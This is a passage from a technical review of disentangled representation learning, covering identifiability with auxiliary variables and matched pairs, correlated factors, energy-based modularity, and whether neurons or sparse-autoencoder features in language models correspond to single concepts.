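ICA beat whitening alone for all six genes, though only by 0.004 to 0.025, and the random rotation mostly made results worse. The classifier uses decision trees that test one coordinate at a time, so its performance depends on the choice of axes. The true biological factors are unknown, so we can't check whether any coordinate follows exactly one of them. But the results indicate that ICA found axes on which biological and technical differences are easier to separate.

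Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that the distance assumption is hard to test. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, they could vary how well the decoder preserved distances, and better preservation gave more similar representations from run to run. This result supports the claim about agreement between runs, but testing the claim about true factors would require measuring distances between the factors themselves.

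### Time, environments and matched pairs

All the approaches so far treat the data as one unlabelled pile. Another option is to collect something extra with each observation, such as the time, the place or a class label. Following the usual notation, call this auxiliary variable u. As Gresele and colleagues summarise this work, the basic assumption is that the factors are independent once u is known:

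p(z | u) = p(z1 | u) · p(z2 | u) · ... · p(zn | u).

The two Gaussian factors rotated by 30° show why u can help. With a single dataset, no test could detect the rotation. Now suppose that the data come from two places. In one, both factors have variance 1, and in the other, z1 has variance 4 while z2 still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated coordinates in the second place is

sin 30° · cos 30° · (1 − 4) ≈ −1.30,

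so they are no longer independent there. Only multiples of 90° keep the coordinates uncorrelated in both places. But if both variances rose to 4, the cloud would be round in both places and the second dataset would add nothing. The factors must respond differently to u.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u comes from a different observation. To succeed, the classifier has to learn how the distribution of x depends on u. With a suitable architecture and unlimited data, its internal features recover each factor up to relabelling. For n factors, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u whose effects differ enough that none is redundant. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*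 (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2020) obtained a related result for VAEs by letting the reference distribution depend on u.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because a swirl that preserves the factors' distribution for one value of u will generally not preserve it for another.

Matched pairs can line up the axes more directly. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) considers pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as a scene before and after someone moves an object. Suppose that exactly one property changes within each pair in the coin-toss world. The clean encoder's output then always changes in one coordinate, while the output of the encoder that stores position and "match" changes in one when the colour changes but two when the object moves, so the pairs distinguish the two encoders.

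Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, knowing how many factors changed in each pair is enough, without knowing which ones. Their practical method doesn't need even the number. It encodes both images, estimates from the encodings which coordinates stayed the same, and averages those coordinates across the pair before decoding. On several benchmark datasets, training on such pairs reliably produced disentangled representations, whereas the results of unsupervised methods had depended heavily on the random seed.

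The choice of pairs also determines what counts as a factor. If the bar slides without changing width in some pairs and widens about its centre in others, the method will find centre and half-width. If only one edge moves in each pair, it will find the two edges. If every move also changes the colour, the method will not separate movement from colour, however many pairs it is given.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

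A common objection to all these results is that their conditions concern the true factors, which the user doesn't have. The objection applies even to widely used methods that need no labels, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. One identifiability theorem for contrastive learning requires the alterations to shift the true factors equally in all directions, and Nelson and colleagues note that nobody can verify this without access to those factors.

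A model can fit the data well even when its assumption of independence within each place is false, so a good fit is weak evidence for that assumption. In the Gaussian example with two places, a method that uses only covariances will always find axes on which both datasets are uncorrelated, whether or not the real factors are, because such axes exist for any two covariance matrices. Adding a third place tests the assumption, since three covariance matrices usually have no such axes in common. If they do, the assumption becomes more credible, though the data could still contain dependence that covariances don't measure.

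Matched pairs have an advantage here if someone makes them deliberately. An experimenter who turns a lamp up and changes nothing else knows what changed without having to infer it from the picture. What changed is less certain in pairs taken from ordinary video, because an object that moves may also turn, cast a different shadow or pass behind something else.

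## What happens when the factors are not independent?

In most real datasets, the factors depend on one another. Taller people tend to have longer feet, and cows stand on grass more often than on sand. Independent coordinates then have to mix the factors, so penalizing dependence between coordinates works against disentanglement. But networks don't always mix dependent factors. Under some training constraints, whether they do depends mainly on which combinations of factor values occur, rather than how often.

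### Independent coordinates must mix correlated factors

Suppose that r1 follows only z1 and r2 follows only z2, and that no information is lost. Then r1 = h1(z1) and r2 = h2(z2) for two invertible functions, and therefore

z1 = h1⁻¹(r1) and z2 = h2⁻¹(r2);

if p(r1, r2) = p(r1) p(r2), then p(z1, z2) = p(z1) p(z2).

The second line holds because independent variables stay independent when each is relabelled separately. So if the factors are dependent, no coordinates can be both independent and disentangled.

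For example, let z1 be foot length and z2 height, both Gaussian with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference have covariance 1 − 1 = 0, so these two coordinates are independent:

r1 = (z1 + z2)/√3.6 and r2 = (z1 − z2)/√0.4.

r1 measures overall size, and r2 measures how long the feet are for the person's height. Raising height alone by one unit raises r1 by 0.53 and lowers r2 by 1.58.

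*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for models that generate data from independent coordinates, as a standard VAE does. When the factors are dependent, such a model can match the data distribution only if its coordinates are entangled. A disentangled model would draw foot length and height independently, so it would produce tall people with tiny feet far too often. Its average log-likelihood would be below the best possible value by at least the total correlation of the factors, which is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 in this example.

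When the factors are dependent, the disentangled model fits the data worse than some entangled models. This is worse than the situation in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, where the factors are independent and the disentangled model fits exactly as well as its entangled alternatives. Labelling the factors does not solve the problem if training still penalises dependence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of a representation can fail even when every factor has a label.

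### How correlation appears in trained networks

The proof concerns the best possible fit, and real VAEs have other influences on their axes, such as the form of their noise. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 4,260 networks on correlated data. They took images from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D and sampled them so that two factors rose together, with probability

p(z1, z2) ∝ exp(−(z1 − αz2)² / 2σ²),

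where α matches the scales of the two factors. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All the other factors varied independently.

The main part of the study used 2,880 networks, spanning the same six unsupervised VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. To measure how much two factors shared coordinates, Träuble and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each factor from the representation. They linked each factor to the coordinates the trees used, then removed the weaker links step by step. The score for a pair of factors is the link strength at which the two separate, so a higher score means more entanglement.

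| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robotic arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, but the increase was large only on Shapes3D. On the other two, the networks had not separated the factors well to begin with.

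At the strongest correlation, the Shapes3D network with the best DCI score had coordinates much like those in the foot-length example. One coordinate followed the main trend, along which size and viewing angle changed together, and the other captured departures from that trend. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, showed no clear relation to the strength of the correlation. When the experimenters computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, DCI detected the entanglement, but the other scores mostly did not.

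The same network could still reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. In a plot of the two entangled coordinates, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new combinations fell roughly where that grid would extend. The coordinates still encoded both factors in an orderly way, although the grid was not aligned with the axes.

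### Removing the entanglement with labels or pairs

When a representation mixes two correlated factors linearly, a few labelled examples can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used labels to find the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.15.

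Linear regression failed in some cases, such as when one factor was a colour category with no natural order. A small neural network trained on 1,000 labelled examples helped in these cases, lowering the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16. The examples came from a sample without the correlation, which someone would have to collect deliberately.

Matched pairs worked even better. Träuble and colleagues trained another 360 networks with the method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues, on pairs of images that differed in one factor. The pairs preserved the correlation, so if object size changed, its new value had to be plausible for the viewing angle, and the change was often small. At every strength of correlation, the networks still disentangled the factors much better than the unsupervised ones did, often with a perfect DCI score.

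As in the coin-toss world, such pairs make it possible to distinguish coordinates that mix factors from those that do not. The method still compares the coordinates with a reference distribution in which they are independent, so the disentangled networks fit that distribution somewhat worse. The remaining 1,020 networks used pairs in which the experimenters could set some correlated factors freely, and gave similar results.

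### Why the corners matter to an energy-saving network

Even without a penalty on dependence, other constraints can push a network to give each factor its own unit. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) studies networks with two constraints taken from biology. A unit's activity cannot be negative, just as a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, and training penalizes the energy used by activity and connection weights. Many artificial networks are similarly constrained by weight decay and by the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

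Suppose that z1 and z2 are uncorrelated, have mean 0, and each range from −1 to 1. A unit that follows one factor needs a constant, called a bias, to keep its activity from going negative. Two separate units would be

r1 = z1 + 1 and r2 = z2 + 1,

with an average squared activity of E[z1²] + E[z2²] + 1 + 1. A mixed unit r = z1 + z2 + b has an average squared activity of E[z1²] + E[z2²] + b². The first two terms are the same, so the comparison is between 2 and b².

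If both factors sometimes equal −1 in the same case, their sum can be as low as −2. The mixed unit then needs a bias of b = 2, and its squared bias is 4, twice the total for the separate units. If the lowest values never occur together, one corner of the square of possible combinations is missing. If the sum then never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, and its squared bias is 1.44, less than the separate units' total of 2. The two arrangements have the same total when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

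The comparison shows whether the network can save energy by shifting a small part of the encoding from the separate units to an extra, mixed unit. The separate units must remain because a decoder could not recover two factors from one mixed unit. Separate units already minimise the energy used by the weights, so a small shift hardly changes it. Whether the shift saves energy therefore depends on whether it reduces the energy used by activity.

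### The theorem and its rectangular case

Dorrell and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder that receives the factors, reconstructs them perfectly and has more units than factors. They proved that in the lowest-energy network, every unit encodes at most one factor if and only if every mixed unit would use more energy than the separate units that could replace it. This condition depends on the correlations between pairs of factors and on the outer boundary of the data, but not on how heavily training penalises weights relative to activity.

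The condition also has a geometric form. The factors' minimum values and correlations determine an ellipse (an ellipsoid for more than two factors). The units separate exactly when the ellipse fits inside the data's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. For the two uncorrelated factors above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the full square, but a straight cut across a corner hits the circle if the cut is at z1 + z2 = −1.41 or closer to the centre.

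If the data include every corner of the rectangle of possible values, the units always separate, however unevenly the data are spread within it. The fruit example from the opening section includes all four corners. Here z1 is 1 for bananas and −1 for strawberries, and z2 is 1 for yellow and −1 for red. Each common kind makes up 45% of the images and each rare kind 5%, so the correlation between shape and colour is 0.8.

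| Data | Two separate units | Mixed unit based on z1 − z2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of fruit | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| No yellow strawberries | about 3.8 | about 0.2 |

The entries are average squared activities. With all four kinds of image present, separate units have lower average squared activity than mixed ones, despite the strong correlation. Without yellow strawberries, z1 − z2 is never negative, so the mixed unit needs no bias and is active only for red bananas. Removing this 5% of the images therefore gives mixing the lower average. A penalty on dependence would favour mixing in both cases.

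### Tests in nonlinear networks

The proof covers only linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested its main prediction in nonlinear ones. If the boundary matters most, removing combinations of factor values from a corner of the rectangle should cause more mixing than adding correlations that leave the rectangle intact, even when both changes make the factors equally dependent.

In one test, the network saw a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. It had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. These two numbers served as the factors. With all combinations equally common, the hidden units separated the factors, but only if the network had the non-negativity constraint and the energy penalties. The experimenters then changed the training data in three ways:

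- **Cutting a corner.** They removed combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 grid of factor values. Removing a single combination did not cause mixing, but removing more did.
- **Removing a diagonal.** They removed combinations along the diagonals, starting from the centre. This made the factors dependent but left most of the boundary in place, and caused much less mixing.
- **Adding correlation.** They duplicated examples along a diagonal, so that some combinations became more common but none disappeared. This also caused much less mixing than cutting a corner.

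An autoencoder with three factors showed the same pattern, as did a disentanglement method trained on 12,288 realistic computer-generated images. That method had no non-negativity constraint, but heavily penalising its weights and limiting each coordinate to ten values had a similar effect. In these experiments, correlations that kept the rectangle still reduced the separation somewhat, so the boundary was the main influence but not the only one.

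The theory may also explain why two neuroscience experiments on grid cells gave different results. Grid cells, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. In recordings by Boccara and colleagues (2019), rewards changed this spacing, so the cells carried information about both position and reward. In recordings by Butler and colleagues (2019), the cells continued to carry information about position alone. Reward and position were statistically dependent in both experiments, but only Boccara and colleagues used fixed reward sites that made some combinations of reward and position impossible.

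Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a simulated network that tracked its position and its displacement from a reward. As they increased the share of rooms with fixed reward sites, the units stayed separate until every room had them. The explanation came after the recordings, so it still needs an experiment designed to test it.

### Limits of the theory

The most important limitation is the assumption of perfect reconstruction, which gives a rare combination as much influence over the bias as a common one. In practice, a network may reconstruct rare cases poorly to save energy. Dorrell and colleagues show this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which has a probability of 1%. The units separated the factors when reconstruction errors were penalised heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network reconstructed the rare point poorly and mixed the factors. A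 few yellow strawberries in the data might therefore not be enough for a network to represent shape and colour in separate units.

The result also depends on how one measures energy. If the penalty is on absolute activity rather than squared activity, the theory no longer guarantees separate units, because a mixed arrangement can incur exactly the same penalty. For factors with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, Dorrell and colleagues proved that independent ranges are sufficient for separation, but did not establish when they are necessary.

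The linear theorem also assumes that the network receives the factors themselves, whereas real data mix them. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to data of the form x = Az, where the matrix A mixes the factors z. If two factors change the data in similar or opposite directions, the penalty on weights favours units that combine them. The ellipse then depends on A as well as on the factors, and the strength of the weight penalty also matters. Mixing in the data can make units combine factors they would otherwise separate, or the reverse. So even in the linear case, the range of the factors alone does not determine whether units separate them.

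### Methods that require only independent support

If the range matters more than the frequencies, a training penalty could target the range directly. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaced statistical independence with the weaker requirement that the support factorise: every possible value of z1 must be able to occur with every possible value of z2, however rarely. The four kinds of fruit meet this requirement even though their shape and colour are not independent. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) had reached the same principle from the study of causality.

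To compute the penalty for two coordinates, Roth and colleagues take the values of each coordinate in a batch of images and form every possible pair. They measure the distance from each pair to the nearest encoding of an actual image, and the largest of these distances is the penalty. Suppose two factors fill the square from −1 to 1. If each coordinate encodes one factor, every pair lies near an actual encoding and the penalty is close to 0. If the coordinates instead encode the sum and difference of the factors, the encodings fill a diamond, and the pair (2, 2) is 1.41 away from the nearest possible encoding.

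For more than two coordinates, the method sums these distances over all pairs. It does not require every combination of all the coordinates to occur, a condition no realistic dataset could satisfy. The method also needs a reconstruction term, because an encoder that gave every image the same coordinates would have a penalty of 0.

Factorised support is not enough to identify the factors when the mixing is nonlinear. The swirled coordinates from the impossibility theorem fill the same square as the true factors, so there are no gaps to penalise. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like ordinary VAEs, relies on the architecture to favour the right axes. The identifiability theorem of Simon and colleagues requires both a full range of combinations and orthogonality.

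Across more than 20,000 networks, the support penalty generally improved disentanglement. The table gives median DCI disentanglement for networks trained on Shapes3D with various correlations and tested on uncorrelated images.

| Correlation in training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair of factors | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 |
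| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all the others | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The penalty raised the score in every row, including the one without correlation, but scores still fell as more factors became correlated. This may be partly because the training data violated the method's assumption of factorised support. For the correlated pairs, Roth and colleagues used Träuble and colleagues' formula with σ = 0.1, which makes an opposite corner e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a point on the main trend. No sample of realistic size would contain such a corner, so the support was factorised only in theory.

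*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports better results on Shapes3D with the same strength of correlation. Its method recombines parts of the representations of different images and trains the network so that the results are valid images, without an independence penalty. The DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs of factors. The architecture also differs from Roth and colleagues' VAEs, so the higher scores cannot be attributed to the lack of a penalty alone. However, the small decline shows that a method can still disentangle strongly correlated factors.

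When labels are available, another option is to require independence only after taking the known factors into account. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* recommends this conditional form and finds that the resulting representations are robust to changes in the correlations. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) names conditional independence and factorised support as two ways to avoid the damage that full independence causes, and describes correlated data as relatively underexplored.

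An experimenter may also be able to create the missing combinations. If one factor causes another, certain pairs of values may never arise naturally, but setting the affected factor directly can remove the dependence. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) that data from such interventions can identify the factors up to order and scale, without assumptions about their distribution or how they depend on each other. The guarantee applies to perfect interventions, which fix a factor at a chosen value. With imperfect ones, each recovered factor may still be mixed with a few others.

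## Do single units in language models match single concepts?

Image benchmarks come with a list of factors, so an experimenter can check which coordinate follows which factor. Text has no such list, so researchers who study language models look for concepts, meaning any pattern a person can describe briefly, such as mentions of water or the format of a citation. A unit that matches one concept is the nearest equivalent of a disentangled coordinate. Whether to expect such units depends on the part of the network, because only some parts have axes that differ from any other set of directions.

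### Where a language model has preferred axes

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list through a matrix of weights, computes something from it, and adds the result back through another matrix. If we rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every reading and writing matrix to compensate, the predictions do not change, just as with a rotation between two linear layers. (The normalisation steps between layers need a small adjustment.)

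The model's computation does not require particular axes in the residual stream, but in practice the axes are not entirely arbitrary. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adapts its step size for each weight separately, so unlike plain gradient descent it can treat the axes differently from other directions. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) also cites earlier findings that a few coordinates take unusually large values.

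The feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, are different because their units, the model's neurons, each compute a weighted sum of the residual stream and pass it separately through an activation function. With ReLU, two neurons with inputs (1, 0) output (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by the 30° used earlier, they become (0.87, −0.50), and ReLU sets the negative value to zero, giving (0.87, 0). Undoing the rotation gives (0.75, 0.43), so the rotation has changed the result. By contrast, the next layer can compensate exactly for reordering the neurons or multiplying each by a positive number. ReLU therefore singles out the axes up to reordering and rescaling, the same changes that the definition of disentanglement allows.

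Most current models use gated neurons, which combine two weighted sums, G and U:

a = SiLU(G) · U, where SiLU(G) = G / (1 + e⁻ᴳ).

SiLU(G) is close to G when G is large and close to 0 when G is strongly negative, so G works as a gate. With the gate wide open,

a ≈ G·U = ¼[(G + U)² − (G − U)²].

The activation is strongly positive when G and U are both large, and strongly negative when G is large and U is far below zero. These are different conditions on the text, so researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the sum and the difference of the two weight vectors as the directions that the poles detect.

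Preferred axes make it possible for a neuron to match a concept, but they don't guarantee it. One reason to expect a match is that when two concepts share a ReLU neuron and one pushes it below zero, the neuron's output carries no information about the other. Energy penalties can also favour separate units when the factors' ranges are independent. The main reason to doubt a match is that a model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

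### Superposition and learned dictionaries

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis in 2022 to explain such neurons. Under this hypothesis, as summarised in *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), a model represents concepts as directions in its activations and can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

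Three concepts in a plane show how this could work. Each concept has an arrow of length 1, with 120° between neighbouring arrows. A concept's reading is the dot product of the activation with its arrow, with negative results set to zero. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, their arrows add and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because each concept halves the other's reading. The scheme works well only when few concepts are active at once.

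Directions crowd each other less in higher dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 coordinates and can fit 65,536 directions with a typical cosine of about 0.02 between any two, where 0 means perpendicular. If each direction represents a concept, no rotation can give every concept its own axis, because there are 28 times as many concepts as axes. Superposition therefore causes entanglement that would remain even if the rotation problem were solved perfectly.

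This account moved much of the field away from neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find better ones. An SAE computes a long list of numbers h from an activation x and rebuilds x from it:

h = TopK(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + c.

In this version, TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the dictionary matrix D is a candidate direction for one concept, and D usually has many more columns than x has coordinates.

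SAEs replace the assumption of independence with sparsity. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts ICA, which requires statistically independent components, with sparse coding, which requires only that few components be active at a time. Concepts may therefore be strongly dependent, as "Paris" and "France" surely are in ordinary text. But if two concepts always occurred together, one merged direction would need fewer active components than two separate ones, so sparsity would favor merging them.

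Early results supported the move to dictionaries. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* measured how much of each dictionary feature came from its largest neuron and how much from the next nine, and found that most features were spread over many neurons. The directions in a dictionary also overlap, so changing one feature changes the readings of others. Miller and colleagues found that an SAE's features became nearly perpendicular only when training penalised this overlap.

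### ICA Lens

Training dictionaries is expensive. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They asked how much structure a much cheaper method, ICA, could find in the residual stream. Their procedure treats each layer separately:

1. Record the activations at one million token positions in a public text collection.
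2. Rescale every activation to length 1, so that a few tokens with huge activations do not dominate.
3. Centre and whiten the result and run FastICA, the search for the least Gaussian directions described earlier.
4. Accept the fit once at least 95% of the components have settled. Otherwise halve the number of components and try again.

For GPT-2 Small, the rescaling and the looser acceptance rule raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 of the 12, before any reduction in the number of components. Liu and Han also fitted Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

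In all three models, random directions gave nearly Gaussian distributions, directions from public SAEs gave clearly less Gaussian ones, and ICA directions gave the least Gaussian. This is expected for ICA, which maximises non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. It suggests that optimising for non-Gaussianity and optimising for sparsity find some of the same structure, which makes sense if a concept is absent from most tokens and strongly present in a few.

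Annotators could also interpret most components. They examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model and found a usable label for 142 of the 150, with high confidence for 127. They tested labels on matched sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.4 in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 when "when" replaced "after". (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.) A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 confident labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. These counts cover only ICA components, so they do not show how many random directions would have received a confident label.

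The labels often described something broader than a single word. One component labelled "financial" stayed near zero in a sentence about a library but was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in another sentence. A single occurrence of "bank" also activated separate components for finance, buildings and words that follow "the".

Liu and Han then used two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs:

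- **Sparse probing.** The test picks the k components that differ most between, say, world news and other news, and trains a classifier on those alone. Over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently more accurate than PCA. On the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han compared them, it also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries.
- **Targeted perturbation.** The test deletes the N components most associated with a class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others keep working. ICA did better than the public SAEs for small and medium N. For large N the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it, as one would expect when N components are a much larger share of ICA's short list than of a big dictionary.

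Liu and Han caution that the perturbation score can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings. The two methods overlap only partly. The "after" component had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE direction, which was active on the same word. A Gemma component for contract numbers had a cosine of at most 0.09 with any SAE direction.

These are good results for ICA, but they concern directions that an analyst found after training. ICA rotates away from the residual stream's original coordinates, so its success is not evidence that any of those coordinates matches a concept. Readable components also do not show that the concepts in text are independent, because FastICA returns the least Gaussian directions it can find whether or not the concepts are independent. ICA cannot test whether a model stores more concepts than it has coordinates, because it can return at most as many components as there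 are coordinates.

### The case for neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. The dispute became much more public in October, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons because of a mistake.

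Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in an image network called InceptionV1. That evidence included a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads out that car feature. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained network should have mixed concepts too.

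Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He explains many odd combinations as extensions of a single original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

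Cammarata himself stresses that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. "One main job" is therefore a looser standard than strict disentanglement.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper from November, gave the argument more systematic support. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. They report three main results:

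- **Strong activations do most of the work.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **Few roles per neuron.** They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Short descriptions work.** Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages on which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, when it was strongly active.

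Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "sports" would separate a baseball neuron's passages from most other writing. The simulation test is harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one that responds mostly to Colorado but, rarely, to tornadoes.

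They also included random directions as baselines, which any claim about axes needs. If random mixtures of neurons had equally few modes and were equally easy to describe, the results would reflect the model or the method of description rather than the neurons' axes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises in its title the related problem that a good automated score may not even require a trained network.

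Other work from October suggests that whether a unit matches a single concept depends on how strongly it activates and on the architecture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that individual neurons were polysemantic over broad ranges of activation, but that their top activations could be as consistent as those of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. Neurons matched or beat learned dictionaries on sparse probing but were worse at detecting fine-grained concepts, such as particular pairs of words.

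*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model that lets only its strongest neurons fire. A second language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active on each of 20 new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over those for an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies about 61% accuracy for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% from guessing. That is much lower than Goodfire's 95% for ordinary neurons, though the models and tests are different.

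Clean neurons and successful dictionaries would be compatible if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) predicts this in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that the residual stream has a greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also points to a method that splits MLP weights into active subcomponents and finds fewer of them than there are neurons. The prediction is based partly on toy models, but it would explain why dictionaries help in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

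### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate a neuron's input from its output. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector of weights. The activation can depend on the text in complicated ways, but it only changes how much of w the neuron adds or subtracts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, concentrated on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who listed the texts that activate it would call it polysemantic, and an automated description of those texts does not mention John. Judged by what it adds, the neuron has one clear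 function. (It fires with a negative sign, so "John" corresponds to −w.)

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, because the John neuron fires on unrelated inputs without contributing two unrelated concepts at once. The figure also doesn't show that 99% of neurons are disentangled. In this report's terms, the John neuron's activation depends on at least two factors, since changing the topic to either password tools or the Gospels can raise it.

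To read outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a linear map that translates a direction inside the model into the concepts it represents. The map is an average over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. They describe an improved version that mostly discards these positions.

The practical tests show the same split between input and output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested the input side by using selected neurons to detect harmful text, which depends on what makes the neurons fire. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better on the output side, where adding their vectors to the residual stream steered the model about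 as well as trained methods did.

A fixed output vector need not have a fixed effect, because later layers process it nonlinearly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks when added alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Because Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, they show that such effects are possible, but not that ordinary neurons produce them. The results still undermine the assumption that doubling the strength of a direction always doubles the strength of the same concept.

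### Does the result hold for other models and other texts?

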